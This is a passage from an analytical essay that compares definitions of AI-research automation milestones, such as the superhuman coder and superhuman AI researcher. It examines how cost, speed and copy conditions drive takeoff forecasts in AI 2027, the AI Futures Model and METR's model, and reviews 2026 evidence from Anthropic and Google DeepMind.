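| 5% of compute spending | $270 million | $625 million | $1.5 billion |
| AC limit per engineer-hour | $135 | $313 | $750 |
| SC limit per engineer-hour | $0.15 | $0.35 | $0.83 |
| Human cost parity | $500 | $500 | $500 |

In 2024, an AC would have to be much cheaper than the engineers, but by 2026 it could cost 50% more than they do. Whether the AC condition is stricter than human cost parity therefore depends on the company.

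Cheaper chips would also reduce the cost of running the AI. In Dean's projection, the company's computing power grows 16-fold over the two years, from 250,000 H100-equivalents to 4 million, while its spending grows less than sixfold. An AI that needed 16 times the compute that the SC definition allowed in 2024 would qualify in 2026 without improving, as long as the headcount stayed the same.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew this fast, increasing about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025. Even if a company with that much growth quadrupled its engineering staff, its compute per engineer would roughly quadruple.

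This makes sense for a milestone about what a company can do, because a company with more chips can run more agents. It is less suitable for comparing AIs, because a worse AI at a richer company could qualify before a better one elsewhere. The AI Futures Project's exact test for an AC avoids part of this problem by fixing compute and staff at present-day levels. The AC limits in the table would apply only if each year were treated as the "present day".

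The limits also depend on which compute the company counts. If the hypothetical company used half of its compute for R&D, as OpenAI did in 2025, and counted only that half, its AC limit would fall from $250 to $125 and its SC limit from $0.28 to $0.14.

### Conditions that don't give one price

Some definitions don't translate into a single hourly limit. Suppose "approximately comparable" costs, in the automation threshold of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), means costs within 10% of those for people. The AI could then cost up to $550 per engineer-hour if only labor counts, but up to $750 if the total also includes $4 billion a year of experiments.

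The AI Futures Project's simpler test for an AC depends on whether the company would rather lose its engineers or its AI, and it doesn't set a limit. An AI that cost $1,000 per engineer-hour, and so needed a fifth of the company's compute to match the staff, might still pass.

A milestone can also ignore cost because the underlying model assumes that AI labor is plentiful. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) measures automation as the fraction of tasks that AI can do. People do only the remaining tasks, and one task can't substitute for another. The model includes an amount of AI labor for each automated task but then ignores it, because it assumes that people work more slowly than AIs and therefore limit the pace of research.

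If AI could do 99% of the tasks, the hypothetical company's engineers could concentrate on the remaining 1% and put 100 times as much labor into each. For the other tasks to keep pace, the AI would have to put 100 times as much labor into each of them too, which is 99 times the staff's total work. If the company used 5% of its compute for this, the AI could cost at most about $2.50 per engineer-hour of work. If it cost more, the company would have to spend more on AI labor or accept a smaller speed-up, even with 99% of the tasks automatable.

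### The definitions side by side

In this table, "none" means that a definition sets no explicit condition of that kind. SAR stands for superhuman AI researcher.

| Definition | Cost or compute budget | Speed | Copies | Human reference point | Left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Cheaper than people | None | None | Human workers, at every task | Whose wages, and whether to use the AI's price or running cost |
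| RE-Bench rule | Compute costs no more than the wages for the same result | None | None | People hired to get the same score | Cost of checking the work |
| Davidson's "readily" automated tasks | Profitable to adopt | Adoption possible within a year | Enough to replace everyone doing the task | People now doing the task | How fast the AI must work |
| SC | 5% of compute | 30x | 30 per engineer or researcher | Company's best engineer | Which compute counts, and for how many hours |
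| AC, exact test | 5% of present-day compute | Enough to match the staff's pace | Any number | Whole coding staff without AI | Which date is the present |
| AC, simpler test | None | None | None | All the company's software engineers | How much the company would pay |
| SAR, AI 2027 | As for the SC | 30x | 30 per researcher | Company's best researcher | As for the SC |
| SAR, AI Futures Model | 1% of compute for research taste, 5% for coding | None for research taste | Any number | Researchers who are all as skilled as the best one | Which date is the present |
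| Google's automation threshold | Approximately comparable, all-inclusive | None | None | Any Google team improving AI | Which costs are included |
| Google's acceleration threshold | None | AI progress substantially faster | None | Historical rate of progress | How much faster |
| Anthropic's automation test | Within a factor of 5 | None | Enough to replace the staff | All its research scientists and engineers | Whether experiments count |
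| OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, lagging indicator | None | A model generation in a fifth of the time | None | OpenAI's pace in 2024 | How much AI labor may cost |
| OpenAI's research intern | None | None | None | Skilled researcher working for a few days | Cost of the AI and of supervising it |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Cluster used to train the model | 10–100x | Millions | Nobel Prize winner | Cost per task |
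| METR's 99% automation | None | None | None | People doing the remaining tasks | How much AI labor is available |

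## What the conditions contribute to takeoff claims

Forecasts of a fast takeoff usually estimate how quickly research would go once a company reached a milestone such as the superhuman coder (SC). Much of the argument depends on the milestone's conditions on copies, speed and compute, because skill alone doesn't determine the pace of research. One expensive copy of the best researcher would add one person's work to a staff of a thousand, while 30 fast copies per researcher could speed up the whole company's research.

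AI 2027 measures pace with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much software progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI help. The multiplier includes progress from better algorithms and data but not from buying more chips.

### From a superhuman coder to 5x

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, because the agents would be faster, more numerous and better than most of the human coders. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. If coding took half of their time, for example, and nothing else changed, research would go just under twice as fast.

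Kokotajlo and Lifland get a higher number because they expect a company with so much coding labor to run its experiments differently:

| Change | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Temporarily giving the top project all the compute | 1.5–3x |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2–2x |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2–2x |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1–1.5x |
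| Blind spots that identical copies share | 0.8–1x |

The largest effect comes from reducing the time chips sit idle. A team that normally gets 20% of the compute might go only 1.5 times as fast with all of it, because the chips would be mostly idle while people wrote the next experiment. With an SC, the next experiment is ready almost as soon as the last one ends, so the team might go five times as fast.

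Every range in the table is a guess. Multiplying them gives 5.8x, with a 90% interval of 3.4x to 10x, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5x. They also report that extending the method to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) gives 417x, which they reject as too high, so the method may exaggerate the SC's effect too.

The exact number of copies matters little here, because the estimate depends only on coding taking almost no time compared with everything else. Having 10 copies at 10 times the speed might be enough.

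### From 30 copies at 30 times the speed to 25x

The calculation uses the SAR's conditions directly. Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagine that everyone at the company works 30 times as fast while its compute stays the same, so each researcher has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking. They estimate that this would cut progress per hour of thinking to 22% of its normal rate, which would make research about 7 times as fast overall (30 × 0.22 ≈ 7).

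Then they adjust for the other differences between this sped-up staff and a workforce of SARs:

| Step | Factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | Not given |
| 30 times as many workers | 3 | 1.5–6 |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | 1.25–5 |
| Copies are less diverse than people | About 0.5 | 0.25–0.95 |
| All together | 26 | 8–139 |

The 22% comes from very little data. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that research would go at 60% of its current speed with a tenth of the compute, and answers ranged from 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the median to 40%, because research at the leading companies needs more compute, and then extrapolated from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth. A larger Twitter poll, with 185 responses, asked what ten times the compute would do, and the median answer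 was between 1.2x and 2x.

Without the adjustment from 60% to 40%, extrapolating in the same general way gives a factor of about 14 instead of 7 and would roughly double the final multiplier. The lowest answer in the poll, 20%, gives a factor of less than 3 and a final multiplier of about 10.

The factor of 2.5 for quality comes from the forecasters' survey of their friends in the industry, which only eight people answered. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast if everyone were as good as the company's best person rather than its median one. Because companies already employ some of these top people, Kokotajlo and Lifland use the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5. They estimated the effect of having 30 times as many workers by brainstorming what the extra ones could do, such as watching experiments and stopping them early.

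As a check, Kokotajlo and Lifland used March 2024 interviews about how much faster AI progress would go with 30 copies of everyone working 30 times as fast. The five current and former employees interviewed gave estimates from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert overall progress into software progress, then multiplied by the same factor of 2.5 for quality. This gave 24x, so they adopted 25x.

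The agreement between 26x and 24x is weaker evidence than it looks. Both numbers depend on the same eight friends, and the 24x leaves out the penalty for lost diversity, which would cut it to about 12x. When the five employees estimated each way the copies would help separately, the product of their answers averaged 14x, almost three times their direct estimates. People seem to overestimate a speed-up when they combine estimates of its parts, which is how Kokotajlo and Lifland got both the 5x and the 26x.

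### Most of the 25x comes from copies and speed

In the calculation for the SAR, speed and number of copies together contribute a factor of 7 × 3 = 21. Quality and lost diversity nearly cancel, contributing a factor of only about 1.2. By this method, an AI with the best researcher's skills would therefore have a multiplier of about 1.2 if a company could run it only at human speed, with one copy per researcher.

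To forecast the takeoff, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or more training compute, then divide that time by the multiplier as it rises. The last milestone is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is much better than the best person at every cognitive task.

| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier rises | Median time with AI |
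|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5x to 25x | 0.3 years |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 19 years | 25x to 250x | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250x to 2,000x | 0.16 years |

The estimates are spread widely around their medians. For the step from SAR to SIAR, the 80% interval runs from two weeks to 56 years. Whatever the estimate, halving every multiplier would make each step take twice as long.

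If the SAR's multiplier started at 1.2x instead of 25x and still rose tenfold, the step to a SIAR would take about six years instead of under four months. Six years is too long as a forecast, because AI would get cheaper during that time and the company could run more and faster copies. But the difference shows that a takeoff within a year depends on AI being cheap enough to run in large numbers at high speed, as well as matching the best researcher.

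### The labor and compute equations

The AI Futures Project's newer model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), replaces these guesses with equations for how much faster a company can do experiments with more coding labor, more compute or both.

Ten times as many coders don't finish a project ten times as fast, so the model first discounts the extra copies by raising the amount of parallel labor to a power of about 0.5, roughly its square root. The result, called serial labor, is the equivalent speed-up of the original staff. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a reason for this kind of discount in research generally: doubling everything in a factory at least doubles its output, but two research teams that do the same work produce one discovery twice, and the second copy is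 nearly worthless.

Speed counts in full, but the number of copies counts only as its square root. Thirty copies at 30 times the speed therefore count as 30 × √30, or about 164 times the original staff's serial labor. That figure is the square root of the 27,000-fold increase in parallel labor in the corrected AI 2027 forecast.

The model then combines serial labor *L* with experiment compute *C*, both measured relative to today, to get the rate at which the company can do experiments:

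X = (αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute has diminishing returns too, so *C* is the amount of experiment compute raised to the power of 0.65. The weight *α* sets the relative importance of compute, and *ρ* sets how easily one input can replace the other. If *ρ* were 0, enough labor could make up for any shortage of compute. If it were a large negative number, the scarcer input would limit the rate of progress. The forecasters' median estimate of *ρ* is about −0.155, which makes labor and compute weak complements. Extra labor keeps helping, but by less and less, and the total gain has a ceiling.

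If labor and compute have equal weights, which is an assumption for illustration, and compute stays constant, an SC's 164-fold increase in serial labor makes experiments about 8 times as fast. Raising 164 to the power −0.155 gives 0.454, and averaging that with 1 (for compute) gives 0.727. Raising 0.727 to the power 1/−0.155 gives 7.8.

| Workforce for each coder today | Serial labor | Pace of experiments |
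|---|---|---|
| 2 workers at human speed | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 30 at human speed | 5.5x | 2.2x |
| 900 at human speed | 30x | 4.4x |
| 1 at 30 times human speed | 30x | 4.4x |
| 30 at 30 times human speed | 164x | 7.8x |

Equal weights are at least plausible. They imply that a company with a tenth of its experiment compute would work at 45% of its current pace, close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed. They also imply a ceiling of about 87x, however much coding labor the company has.

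The forecasters' 90% interval for this ceiling, the pace of research with infinite coding labor, runs from 2 to 201 times today's pace. If *ρ* stays the same and the weights are changed to fit a ceiling of 2x, an SC would make experiments only 1.4 times as fast. With a ceiling of 201x, it would make them almost 11 times as fast. The discount for copies matters less. Using a power of 0.3 or 0.8 instead of 0.5 changes the 7.8x result to about 6x or 11x, respectively.

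The choice of 30 matters even less than the ceiling. With equal weights, requiring an SC to run only 10 copies at 10 times the speed would give 4.5x, and requiring 100 copies at 100 times the speed would give 13x, so a hundredfold increase in total work would only triple the pace.

### The same name, different takeoffs

The equations also imply a smaller minimum research speedup for an automated coder (AC). An AC that barely qualifies does as much coding as the human staff. If the company keeps its coders and runs the AC alongside them, it has twice as much parallel labor and runs experiments 1.2 times as fast.

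Even this small gain depends on the compute budget. Suppose the company uses 20% of its compute for experiments and takes the AC's chips from that share. If the AC uses 5% of the company's compute, leaving 15% for experiments, the gain shrinks from 1.2x to 1.08x. If an AI needed 15% to do the same work, leaving 5%, experiments would go at 0.74 times the old pace, and the company could end up doing less research than before it replaced its coders.

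The first real AC will probably do much better than the minimum its definition requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead expect a company's engineers to work 20 to 32 times as fast with AI by then. If all of that counted as serial labor, experiments would go about 4 times as fast. But this forecast is based on how they expect AI's abilities to develop, and the definition of an AC doesn't guarantee it.

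Research taste multiplies these numbers, since a company learns more from the same number of experiments if it chooses better ones. The AI Futures Model gives a one-in-a-thousand researcher 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, or about 3.4 times the average for the whole staff. An AI with that much taste and an SC's labor would make research about 26 times as fast (7.8 × 3.4), close to AI 2027's 25x. But the new version of the SAR has no 30-fold conditions, so an SAR with the same taste and the minimum coding labor would make research only about 4 times as fast.

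A reader who applied AI 2027's 25x figure to "SAR" in a forecast from late 2026 could therefore be wrong by a factor of six. The true gap should be smaller, since the first SAR will probably exceed the minimum too, but how much smaller depends on running costs that the new definition doesn't specify.

### The Amdahl's law objection

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that doesn't get faster limits how much faster the whole can get. If that part took 10% of the original time, the whole can become at most 10 times as fast, even if everything else takes no time.

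*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this to the multipliers of 25x, 250x and 2,000x. Besides designing and running experiments, AI research includes collecting and cleaning data, building evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. Suppose it consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI helps little with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can't go more than 100 times as fast. A multiplier of 2,000x would require almost every activity to speed up.

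Kokotajlo and Lifland had answered a version of this objection in their forecast. They imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but doesn't help carry them out, which takes half of researchers' time. If the experiments it chooses are five times as valuable, the company makes much more than twice as much progress from the same amount of work, even though Amdahl's law seems to limit such an AI to a 2x speedup. The slow steps don't set a fixed limit because better choices increase what the company gets from them.

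The essay replies that research isn't simply a product of two factors, and that better choices can't make up for every slow activity. It also notes that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire later than coding. This seems right for the SC, whose definition requires no research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland's example helps defend a SIAR's 250x much more than an SC's 5x.

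In the discussion that followed, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a stronger reply based on the conditions. A SAR can by definition do the best human researcher's whole job, so no activities are left that only people can do. Even if it were no better than people at the ten hardest activities, and extra copies didn't help with them, it would do them 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit in the example from 100x to 3,000x.

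The critic accepted this as a narrow technical point and said the objection came mainly from misunderstanding how broad the milestones were. Lifland added that a SAR might be worse than people at a few activities, but not at many and not by much, because it has to do the whole job 30 times as fast.

Greenblatt's reply relies on making the milestone harder to reach. If ten activities are especially hard to automate, a company will spend years with fast, cheap AIs that can do the other 190 before it has a SAR, and the takeoff that begins with a SAR will come later. Putting 30-fold speed into the definition moves the uncertainty from how fast progress will be after the milestone to when the milestone will arrive. Combining the 25x from this forecast with a date from a looser definition leaves out the extra time needed to meet the speed condition.

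The reply doesn't address experiments, because the 30-fold speed condition ignores the time spent waiting for them. Greenblatt agreed that a compute shortage could be very important, and thought the serious question was how far better labor could get around it. The best employee at an AI company may already get ten times as much out of the same compute as the typical one. Extrapolating well beyond the best person suggests gains of 100x or more, but nobody has observed a researcher that good. Overall, Greenblatt thought that AI 2027's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, and that together these made a slower takeoff more likely.

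### A model that builds the objection in

The simpler model that METR published in February 2026 applies Amdahl's law in full, because the tasks left to people always set the pace of labor. If AI can do a fraction *f* of the tasks, people can put 1/(1 − *f*) times as much labor into each of the rest. Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who wrote the model, assumed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which means 1.3 to 2 times as much labor per remaining task.

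At constant compute, the 100-fold increase in labor from 99% automation would make research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast, because the model raises labor to an assumed power of about 0.1 to 0.35. The top of this range is no higher than AI 2027's multiplier for a superhuman coder.

Even so, in most of the model's simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, and this growth raises output more than labor growth does. Kwa deliberately left out full automation, superhuman research taste and any tendency for progress to become easier over time.

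A slow takeoff in this sense could still transform the world within a decade. But it would depend on companies continuing to buy enormous numbers of chips, while the takeoff in AI 2027 could happen on the chips a company already had. The model also assumes that AI labor is plentiful.

### Whether progress feeds on itself

A high initial multiplier doesn't guarantee an explosion. Better software could let AI researchers improve software even faster, but progress could also slow if the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than the researchers' abilities.

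Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, separates three quantities: the initial speed-up when AI takes over AI research, the returns to further research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The returns, called *r*, are roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. The value of *r* falls as easy improvements run out, and it is lower if researchers working in parallel hinder each other.

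If research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency and compute stays constant, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long, so progress speeds up. With an *r* of 0.8, each takes 19% longer.

Conditions on copies and speed affect the initial speed-up far more than they affect *r*. Two companies' AIs could have equal skill and the same *r* of 1.2, while one company can run enough copies for an initial speed-up of 10x and the other only enough for 2x. Progress would accelerate at both, but the second company would take five times as long to reach a given level. With an *r* of 0.8, progress would slow down at both, and the first company's extra copies would only give it a faster start.

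A forecaster can't predict an intelligence explosion from a milestone without an estimate of *r*, and the estimates differ widely. Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation implied an *r* of about 4. They reported that Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and had since fallen to 1.2. They thought Davidson's method was too pessimistic because it mainly measures how much less compute a newer algorithm needs to match an older AI, so it could miss much of the value of abilities that the older algorithm wouldn't have reached with any realistic amount of compute.

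In the AI Futures Model, the feedback would instead come from better research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments. Additional coding labor helps less as experiment compute becomes scarce, so a fast takeoff usually requires AIs' taste to improve faster than good ideas become harder to find. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling of AI's effect on research took about 30% less time than the last. In the AI Futures Model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if better taste were the only source of progress.

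This difference soon outweighs any difference in starting speed. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take about 10 months at AI 2027's rate and six and a half years at the newer model's median rate. The doublings speed up in 38% of the newer model's simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as quickly as in AI 2027.

Takeoffs in the model are faster than improvements in taste alone would produce, because compute and coding also improve. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from an AC to ASI in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because companies with abundant AI labor could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo called the model the best of its kind but trusted it less for predicting takeoff than for predicting dates.

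### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

This theory had little data behind it in 2025. By the middle of 2026, companies were using enough AI labor to compare the formulas with experience, although outsiders still can't observe how many copies are working or how fast they finish tasks.

*When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026) calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, an eightfold increase in code would let them do 2.8 times (√8) as much research. Kwa lowers this to 2.3 to 2.7 times to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code.

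AI may also write more lines of code to do the same job. In an early-2025 trial by METR, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same were true at Anthropic, researchers would get only 1.8 to 2.1 times as much done. Kwa's central estimate is around 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree with it. That estimate would be too high if people used AI to write a lot of code that barely helps their research.

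The need for compute to run experiments reduces the effect further. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to serial labor to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. Making researchers 2.8 times as productive then makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a factor of 3.5. The 1.8x speedup is close to the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues later derived from METR's review of Anthropic. Anthropic has apparently got most of the way to a doubling without an AI that can replace its coders, so the acceleration begins before the milestones are reached.

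At Google DeepMind, AI also wrote most of the production code by October 2026, but the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them.

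The report is good evidence against inferring a takeoff from the share of code that AI writes. AI could write nearly every line while people spent most of their day explaining what they wanted and checking the result. The report is weaker evidence that AI wasn't helping. If AI had doubled the useful code Google's researchers produced, the formulas Kwa uses would imply a speed-up of only about 1.2x, which could be hard to distinguish from the effects of more chips and staff.

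About seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a very different account. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI doing research alone.

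The two statements can both be true if AI became much more useful between Argon and the later Gemini 4 models, or if it was a major factor in progress that would otherwise have slowed. Releasing models more often also doesn't necessarily mean improving them faster. But Kavukcuoglu gave no number showing a speed-up, and an executive's interview remark is weaker evidence than a capability index. For now, the October report is the better guide to how much AI had changed Google's pace, at least up to Argon.

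More detailed data could settle some of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they divide their compute, how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than labor. With these records, a company could see whether running more AI workers took chips away from experiments and whether it sped up research.

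The records would be harder to use for choosing between the formulas, because the formulas agree fairly well at the levels of AI labor that companies might soon observe and disagree by a factor of two only at the level where AI 2027's takeoff begins. If a company's parallel labor grew tenfold while its compute stayed constant, the AI Futures equation with equal weights predicts that experiments would go 1.7 times as fast, and Greenblatt's formula predicts 1.9 times for research as a whole. With an SC's labor, the predictions are about 8 and 17 times, because Greenblatt's formula has no ceiling.
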